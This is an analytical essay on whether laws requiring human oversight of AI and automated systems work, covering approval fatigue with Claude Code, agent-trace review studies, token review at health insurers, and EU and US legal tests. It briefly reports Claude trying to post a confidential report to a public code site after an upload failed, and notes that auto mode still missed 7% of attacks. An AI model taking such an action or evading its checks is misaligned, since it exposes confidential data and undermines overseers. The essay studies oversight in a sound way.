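On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had missed one of its eight servers when installing new software, and an obsolete function on that server started sending orders as soon as the market opened. Knight traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found in 2013 that the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed them as alerts.

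Knight's staff intervened once they noticed the losses, but one of their attempts made things worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too. The staff had the authority and expertise to act, and the emergency was obvious, but they didn't know the cause and had no time to find it.

American law addresses this problem with automatic controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to use controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The SEC penalised Knight for inadequate controls of this kind. Exchanges also normally stop trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close.

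Under both rules, people still choose the limits beforehand, when they have weeks to think about them, and the 15-minute halt gives traders time to work out what is happening. In the terms used for human oversight, the people who set the limits are over the loop, and the machine has the power to stop trades. A legislator could slow trading until a person could approve each order, but that would amount to abolishing automated trading rather than overseeing it.

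### Autonomy: approving what a software agent does

A software agent, unlike a car, can wait for a person to approve its next step. Suppose an employee asks one to arrange a shipment, and it takes 200 steps to compare prices online, fill in forms, email a haulier and pay a deposit. If she spends 30 seconds approving each step, the review will take 100 minutes, which may be longer than arranging the shipment herself. She knows what she wanted, which the agent can only infer from her instructions. Since she has both this knowledge and the time to check each step, the review is limited by her attention.

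Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop looking closely at what they approve. The best data on it come from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. In its standard manual mode, Claude Code asked for permission before running commands on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

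That number is weak evidence by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. Anthropic therefore measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were joining an ordinary programming study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

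An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that it blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the automated check alone. To stop those six additional commands, the testers would have had to answer every request.

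Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have taken less care than real users. The published figures also omit how often auto mode blocked safe commands in this experiment, which the break-even calculation requires. Still, real users would have to catch dangerous commands at several times the testers' rate to stop even half of them.

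Many users choose not to approve each action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let at least some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users did so more often. A law could require the tool to show these requests, but getting people to read them would be harder.

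#### Checking the agent's work afterwards

The user can instead let the agent finish, then check the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in a trace, with explanations and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

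In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common mistake, made in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the price for a child when it could not find it. Only three of the participants affected noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

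The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each statement to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. But the participants' explanations also suggest that the format mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, although an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

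For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and tested it against a version of the original. Participants had about five minutes to judge whether each finished answer was correct. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the old interface. Those who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster on average with the new interface, although with so few people this could also be chance. The new interface also seems to have made people surer of their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the old interface and 4.8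 with the new one.

These participants had nothing else to do and could repeat the task themselves in a browser. A reviewer with a full workload would probably do worse.

Professional programmers also do most of their checking at the end. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used programming agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the task with it and reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely watched it work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the log to see that things looked right.

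The developers relied on shortcuts in their reviews. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The first shortcut misled people in the Magentic-UI studies. The developers also complained that they had to reread everything whenever the agent fixed a mistake, because it might have changed something elsewhere.

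They didn't apply the same scrutiny to everything, though. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted the interviews in July and August 2025 and chose heavy users at well-resourced companies, so the results may not describe less experienced users or agents that now work unattended for hours. But the interviews suggest that skilled people adjust their oversight to the stakes when they are free to choose, and a uniform requirement would prevent that.

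#### Checkpoints before irreversible acts

A defender of human approval can reply that nobody needs to approve all 200 steps of the shipping task. Opening a website or comparing prices does no harm, and a person can correct a draft email later. Only sending the booking, paying the deposit and perhaps deleting an old order are hard to undo. At five minutes each, the employee can review these three acts in 15 minutes, and far more closely than she would have reviewed 200 requests. Magentic-UI already works roughly this way, pausing for approval before an action it cannot reverse.

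Given this reply, much of the fourth premise still holds. Such checkpoints are feasible for most software agents, because the agents can wait and few of their actions are irreversible. They also fit Mitchell and colleagues' argument that developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge some actions while the agent is running. Even Anthropic, after reporting its results, recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

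It is less certain that people would catch more errors if checkpoints were rare. The most encouraging sign in Anthropic's data is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. The testers also blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands near the start of a session, before many requests had tired them. Fatigue explains the later fall to 5%, but most of their failures must have another cause. They may have expected every request to be routine. If so, a rare and conspicuous warning might work better, and an experiment could test this by showing people only the irreversible requests.

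Somebody also has to decide which acts are irreversible, which depends on context. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Uploading a file is normally harmless, but once outsiders have copied a confidential report, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A fixed list of dangerous commands might have let it through, because the upload was dangerous due to its destination.

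An automated check can select the few acts that deserve a person's attention, but nobody sees the ones it misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The check still missed 7% of the attacks designed to defeat it.

Approval at a checkpoint is also more useful if the person can do more than accept or refuse. When Magentic-UI prompted users to approve an action, several wanted to propose an alternative, such as a different item or supplier, but could not do so at that point, which made them "trivial monitors" in Chiodo and colleagues' terms.

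For some acts, a deployer can change the task instead of adding a reviewer. If the agent works on a copy of the customer database, a mistaken deletion does no harm until somebody merges the changes. If the bank holds a deposit for 24 hours, an employee can cancel it the next morning. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already listed things the agent was never allowed to delete or run it in an isolated environment. These measures work even when nobody is watching, and they give a reviewer enough time to intervene.

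## How a mandate can make outcomes worse

A human-oversight requirement can have side effects that measuring reviewers' accuracy would not reveal. It can reward companies for hiring reviewers who review nothing, put blame on people who could not have prevented an error, make a bad system look acceptable, depend on skills that staff are losing, and slow down a system that works. The fifth premise of the argument for a uniform rule is that these effects are smaller than the gains.

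The evidence for these harms is uneven. Journalists and courts have documented token review in detail. Researchers have measured loss of skill and the effects of delay, but not in organisations that were legally required to add a reviewer. The claims about blame and false assurance rest mostly on argument, a few cases and some laboratory experiments.

### Token review

A law that covers only fully automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a person. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loans a day, and the lender pays a clerk to confirm each refusal in 20 seconds, which takes less than six hours in total. If the law counts this as human involvement, applicants lose the right to a proper review and get only a 20-second check.

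The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm done by AI, but it excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues argue that this encouraged companies to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. The European Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025.

The best-documented token reviewers are doctors at American health insurers. Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software at one insurer, Cigna, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. The software passed mismatched claims to the company's doctors, who refused them in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors refused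 more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, in an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it dealt with payment for treatment patients had already received. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference, because the doctors' role would have been the same either way. The point about payment is fair, but the patients still got the bills, and Cigna expected only about 5% of them to appeal.

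The requirement for a doctor let Cigna present these refusals as medical judgments. Patients may be less willing to challenge a medical judgment, though the reporting doesn't establish this. The requirement did not cause the refusals, since the software would presumably have refused the same claims without a doctor.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by patients against Cigna go ahead. The insurance plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge did not accept that approving refusals in batches matched that wording. A month earlier, a federal judge in Minnesota had allowed a contract claim against UnitedHealth to proceed, in which patients alleged that an algorithm, rather than clinical staff, decided when to stop paying for rehabilitation. Neither ruling settled whether the allegations were true.

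Human review can also be meaningless because reviewers can't act on what they find. In the UnitedHealth case, staff may have had time to study each patient, but they had almost no freedom to depart from the algorithm. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told them to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length it predicted.

It is hard to measure how often companies add a person to escape a law. New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit of some hiring software, but only if the software's score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule people's conclusions. Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so the researchers could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking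 it, used no such software, or thought their recruiters' involvement exempted them.

### Legal tests for a real reviewer

Lawmakers can refuse to count token review as human oversight. European data-protection authorities did so in joint guidelines on the GDPR in 2018, under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court considered the staff's role little more than symbolic.

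In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A bank had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as trade secrets and argued that the lender had made the decision.

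The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score if a loan officer at the bank signs the decision but nearly always follows the score.

The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. The case was easy because the German judges who referred it had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. A bank that approved a quarter of low-scoring applicants would be much harder to classify.

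The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk under the AI Act, published for consultation this year, apply the same idea. According to Bauer, they treat a system as still high-risk when its human reviewer has no real power to overturn the output.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations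 do not bind the government, and Privacy International notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a response passed without any commitments.

#### California and Colorado from January 2027

Two American states are due to begin opposite approaches on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares their rules.

California's new privacy regulations apply only where software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Cigna's doctors, as the reporters described them, would not meet these conditions. But a company still benefits from having a reviewer, because the rules don't apply to the system at all if the reviewer meets the conditions.

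Colorado's rules reduce that gain by presuming that the software mattered. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November. Under Rule 6.2, a rank, score, classification or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision-making. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that he or she:

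- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out such a review
- reached a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The law presumes that the score influenced the choice, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. The rebuttal fails if the manager just hires the candidate with the highest score.

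This addresses token review better than a definition of "meaningful" alone, because the employer has to produce the evidence and the applicant doesn't have to discover what happened inside the company. The explicit mention of time is also useful.

Business groups object that the presumption discourages the review it is meant to encourage. Crenshaw (2026) made this case for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which responded to an October draft. That draft presumed that the software's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

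The objection is right that agreement doesn't prove that one influenced the other. If a recruiter and a program each make the correct yes-or-no choice 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 82% of cases. The adopted wording that Staney quotes partly addresses this by basing the presumption on the employer having seen the output, but it still treats disagreement as evidence of independence. An employer who wants that evidence on file might welcome a few overrides, whether or not they were correct.

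An employer could also have managers record their choice before they see the score. If the score then played no part in the decision, the presumption should not arise. This would make the managers' judgment independent, but the employer would give up any help the score could have offered.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the reverse presumption for general-purpose AI tools, so that the law would not apply where a human keeps full authority over the decision. That would have restored the incentive to appoint a reviewer who has full authority on paper but no time to use it. The statute may still have a similar gap, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A supplier could try to claim this exclusion for a program that reduces a 12-page application to three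 sentences, even though such a summary can sway a recruiter as much as a score does.

Colorado's approach has no results yet. According to Staney, the rules have been adopted but are not final, and in a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. The presumption also determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

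### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, published in full in 2019, the human operator absorbs the damage, which protects the technology and its makers.

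A mandate can make outcomes worse, and not only unfair, if a company appoints the required overseer without giving that person the means to prevent errors, and investigators or the public then blame the overseer when something goes wrong. If that blame gives the company less reason to repair the system, the same failure can happen again.

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a common example, and it fits the first steps of the argument quite well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She is an imperfect example of someone without control, though, because she could probably have helped if she had been watching the road. The last step of the argument doesn't fit, because Uber didn't carry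 on as before. It suspended its tests, settled with the victim's family and later sold its self-driving division.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. This supports a weaker version of Elish's claim, in which people don't automatically blame the nearest human but do overlook some of the machine's fault when the human also made a mistake. Most people would consider a reviewer's failure to catch an error to be such a mistake.

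Courts can examine more closely than the public does whether a person really controlled a decision. *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents an analysis of Spanish and French law by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta. Her analysis proposes four conditions for such control: access to the relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. An official who sees only a score and must sign 400 letters a day would fail at least the first condition.

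In Silva Urdaneta's account, a claimant still can't make the company pay without showing that the poor oversight caused the harm. The court also has to work out who controlled the conditions that mattered, which could be the employer who set the workload or the developer who designed the screen. This seems fair, but it can be expensive for a claimant, who may have to investigate both companies to find out which one to sue.

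Companies can push blame onto each other in the same way. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. A mandate that places most of the oversight duty on those organisations could make this easier, because developers could blame the organisations' reviewers.

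One remedy is to make companies that sell human oversight pay when the oversight fails. Bauer models this mathematically. A customer can't see whether the people behind an AI service are still able to step in, and they lose that ability when the system works well and they rarely have to use it. A supplier can show confidence in its staff by promising to pay the customer if they fail. Suppose a failure would cost the customer £100,000 and the customer could prove it only half the time. A promise to repay the loss would be worth £50,000 on average, so the supplier would have to promise £200,000 to cover the full loss.

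Courts in some countries will not enforce a contractual payment that exceeds the loss. Suppliers with capable staff then can't distinguish themselves from suppliers whose staff are nominal, and customers have no reason to pay extra for real oversight. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model from legal sources and knows of no court that has accepted preserving staff capability as a reason to enforce a larger payment. The argument is about incentives, and nobody has shown that such penalties improve oversight.

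Blame can make reviewers careful if they are able to find errors, but when they can't, they may protect themselves by following the software, as Albright suggested some bail judges did.

### False assurance

Green argues that human oversight can make governments adopt systems they should have rejected. When critics object that an algorithm is biased or unreliable, an agency promises that a person will check every decision. That weakens the objection, and the agency goes ahead. If the person can't do the checking the agency promised, the public gets a flawed system that the agency would otherwise have rejected.

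Several laws make human involvement a condition of use. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for decisions with serious effects only if those decisions are subject to meaningful human review. Canada requires people to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Under rules like these, an agency can make its use of the software lawful by adding reviewers.

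Green's evidence is about what policies permit and how poorly people oversee algorithms, so it doesn't show that oversight rules increase adoption. Without the review clause, Washington's legislature might have banned these uses of facial recognition, in which case the clause increased them. Or it might have allowed them with no conditions, in which case the clause may have reduced them. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many systems similar agencies adopted with and without an oversight rule.

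There is some experimental evidence for one step, that even a little control makes people much more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast slightly.

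But the people who could adjust the model also forecast better, because more of them used it and it was more accurate than they were. Reassurance helps when people wrongly distrust a useful system and does harm when the system is bad. Green's worry is therefore most serious for systems that nobody has tested properly, where a promise of review can replace the missing test. Green wants agencies to justify both the system and its reviewers with evidence before using either.

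### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch an error only if she knows what the right answer looks like, and people lose skills they don't practise. Bainbridge raised this problem for industrial operators in 1983. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen during some examinations and was switched off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648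 afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear whether the doctors lost skill. Nobody randomly assigned the centres to introduce AI or not, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the doctors' workload had grown sharply. They did 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Tired doctors find fewer growths. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

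Another figure from the study supports the critics. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it, although AI usually raises the detection rate in randomised trials. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or working conditions may have changed. The second explanation seems at least as likely, though both could be partly true.

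If the effect is real, the doctors' skills weakened because they used AI, not because a rule required human oversight. A hospital that removed the doctors would lose those skills faster. But a mandate relies on those skills, and they may weaken after the law takes effect. A detection rate measured in a system's first month could overstate how much reviewers catch two years later, and the reviewers would have no obvious way of noticing the decline.

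The form of oversight probably matters here. Doctors who examine some patients without AI, or make a diagnosis before seeing the software's, get practice they wouldn't get by only confirming the software's findings. But the Polish doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their later examinations, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell.

### Delay and forgone benefit

Waiting for a person can do more harm than the errors that person would catch, as a trial with young diabetes patients shows. Diabetes can damage the retina, and regular eye examinations catch the damage early, but many patients never get one. Since 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed a system that photographs the eye and gives a result without a specialist reading the image.

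Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye examination during a normal diabetes appointment or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all of the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 patients whose AI result was abnormal, 16 then went to a specialist.

A rule that only a specialist may examine these patients would therefore have left most of them unexamined for at least six months, and a specialist's greater accuracy doesn't help patients who don't turn up. But the trial does not show that every kind of human review would have this effect. The harm depends on whether the rule requires a second appointment. If a specialist had instead read the photographs remotely a few days later, all the patients would still have had their eyes photographed, but they would not have received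 the immediate result, which may have persuaded some of them to seek treatment.

A mandate could do similar but smaller harm in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI sorted the scans of half the women, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. A law requiring two human readers for every scan would have prevented this reduction in work, but a law requiring one would not, because a radiologist still looked at each scan.

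A defender of mandates could answer that a hospital that trusts a new system too early may harm patients before anyone notices, whereas a delay is visible. As with driverless trucks, this argument supports a temporary requirement better than a permanent one.

Lawmakers can also add to the delay by how they design a review. Staney reports that when a rejected applicant in Colorado asks for human review, the employer has 45 days to finish it, and AI "may not assist". The ban stops an employer from using one program to answer a complaint about another. But it seems to cover search tools as well as scoring tools, and law students who checked court files with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those who worked without one. An applicant who wants a mistake corrected while the job is still open might prefer the reviewer to have that help.

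## The conditions for effective oversight, and how to test for them

A reviewer prevents harm only if she can change the outcome, knows enough to recognise a mistake, can stay attentive and wants to get it right. Documents and interviews can show an inspector how much time, authority and information reviewers have, but not how many errors they catch. The most direct test is to slip known errors into their normal work and count how many they correct. Two data-protection authorities recommend this test, but the AI Act does not require it.

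### Four conditions, and a failure of each

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to see that something is going wrong and what would help.
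- Self-control: she can choose what to do and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Oversight can fail when only one of these conditions is missing. Suppose a factory worker sees a robot's arm swing towards a colleague and hits the stop button at once, but the button is broken. She knew what to do, reacted in time and meant well, but had no causal power over the robot. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option". Another example would be a form on which an official can object to a decision that takes effect regardless.

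A lecturer who approves an AI system's exam marks can't tell which ones are wrong if she sees the marks but not the students' answers. In that case she lacks epistemic access, even if she is alert, wants to be fair and is free to change any mark.

Self-control can fail through no fault of the overseer. Supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, even if she has working controls, a clear view of every road and a wish to prevent crashes. The operator in the Tempe crash is a less clear example because she was streaming a television programme, which suggests her intentions were also at fault.

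To show why overseers need fitting intentions, Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. An overseer without malice can do similar damage if two of her duties conflict. A human resources manager may have to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by adding people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason to leave it unchanged.

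On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how she handles the risk. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. This result fits the account, but it is about how people see their own role and doesn't show that a real choice helps them catch errors.

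Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because it depends on the use. A robot's overseer may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation. But this means a regulator can't tell from the definitions alone whether a particular reviewer meets them. If "sufficient" knowledge means enough to prevent harm, the best evidence that a reviewer has it is her record of preventing harm.

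### Three aims and three layers in one hospital

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions in a framework for whole organisations. They distinguish three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the last. One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and alerts a radiologist:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the software fails or reaches its limits. For instance, a patient moves and blurs the image, so the radiologist reads the scan without help.
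- Error detection means recognising a bad output and deciding whether to override it. The software reports no bleeding, but the radiologist finds some.
- Synergy means relying on the software when it is right and intervening when it is wrong, to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

A hospital needs a different test for each aim. To test handover, it can have radiologists read old scans without the software and check their accuracy. To test error detection, it needs software outputs that it knows are wrong. To test synergy, it has to compare the radiologists alone, the software alone and the two together. A hospital that has tested only handover knows whether its staff can cope with a server failure, but not whether they would notice a bleed that the software missed.

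Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. The table applies them to the head scans.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they look at | What they can do | A problem they could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | One patient's scan and history, and the software's output | Override the output, ask for a second opinion, call a surgeon | The software missed this patient's bleed |
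| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | Alerts, overrides and incidents over months | Have the software retrained, change the alerts, suspend its use for some patients | The software has missed more bleeds since the hospital replaced its scanner |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits, complaints and reports of harm | Restrict the software or withdraw its approval | The hospital uses the software on patients for whom nobody approved it |

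One radiologist sees too few missed bleeds to notice that they have become more common, so a hospital needs the systemic layer, just as a council needs audits. But the safety staff who look for such trends depend on radiologists to record the misses they find, so a radiologist often has a role in both layers.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring example, they found that two people formally shared the duty to oversee, so each might leave it to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but this exercise isn't evidence that organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

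### What an inspector can check

Two regulators have turned similar conditions into practical questions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) is a self-assessment for EU institutions. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote a guide for any organisation that uses algorithms to make decisions about people. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, in March 2025 and published the final version that July.

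An inspector could use either document to decide what to ask for, but neither is a pass-or-fail test. The EDPS states that its checklist is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". Organisations that commented on the Dutch draft asked whether the guide would have regulatory force, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. The table lists five of the conditions and the evidence for each.

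| Condition | What an inspector can check | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | The number of cases per shift, and how long reviewers spend on each | An experiment found that time pressure makes people rely more on a face-matching system, but the right number of minutes for a given job is a matter of judgment |
| Authority to disagree | Written power to override, and what happened to staff who used it | Mostly case studies, such as the Polish employment offices |
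| Independent information | Whether reviewers see the original documents and can contact the person affected | The faulty scores in Allegheny County support it, but many bail judges had extra information and used it badly |
| Training | Whether reviewers practise on the system's real mistakes | Experimental research supports practice on errors, while support for warnings about automation bias is weaker |
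| Feedback | Whether reviewers learn which of their decisions were wrong | Plausible, but researchers have rarely assigned feedback at random |

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions, but it gives no figures. The Dutch authority says that no single amount of time is ideal for a review and suggests going through the process with reviewers to see how long they need.

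Even with a workload limit, reviewers also have to decide how to use their time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline answers, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to give too many points. The workshops were small, and they show what participants preferred rather than what caught the most errors.

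Formal authority is easy to verify but may mean little in practice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who sees at once that an automated warning about an underperforming employee concerns the wrong person, but who has never been told how to change the record. In Poland, a handbook for employment office staff stated that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check. The EDPS wants operators to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. An inspector could test this by asking who last used that power and what happened to them.

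An inspector can check whether a reviewer has independent information by comparing the reviewer's screen with the software's inputs. If the two are identical, the reviewer can find errors of reasoning but will struggle to find errors in the data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an empty address field, which software might treat as suspicious when the person has a protected address. A reviewer who can telephone the person may resolve this quickly, though the authority warns that such a request can itself distress people.

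Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had faced a system's errors became better at finding such errors later. This supports the EDPS's recommendation that training exercises include known failures. The EDPS also recommends showing confidence scores, but this has less support, since such scores made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

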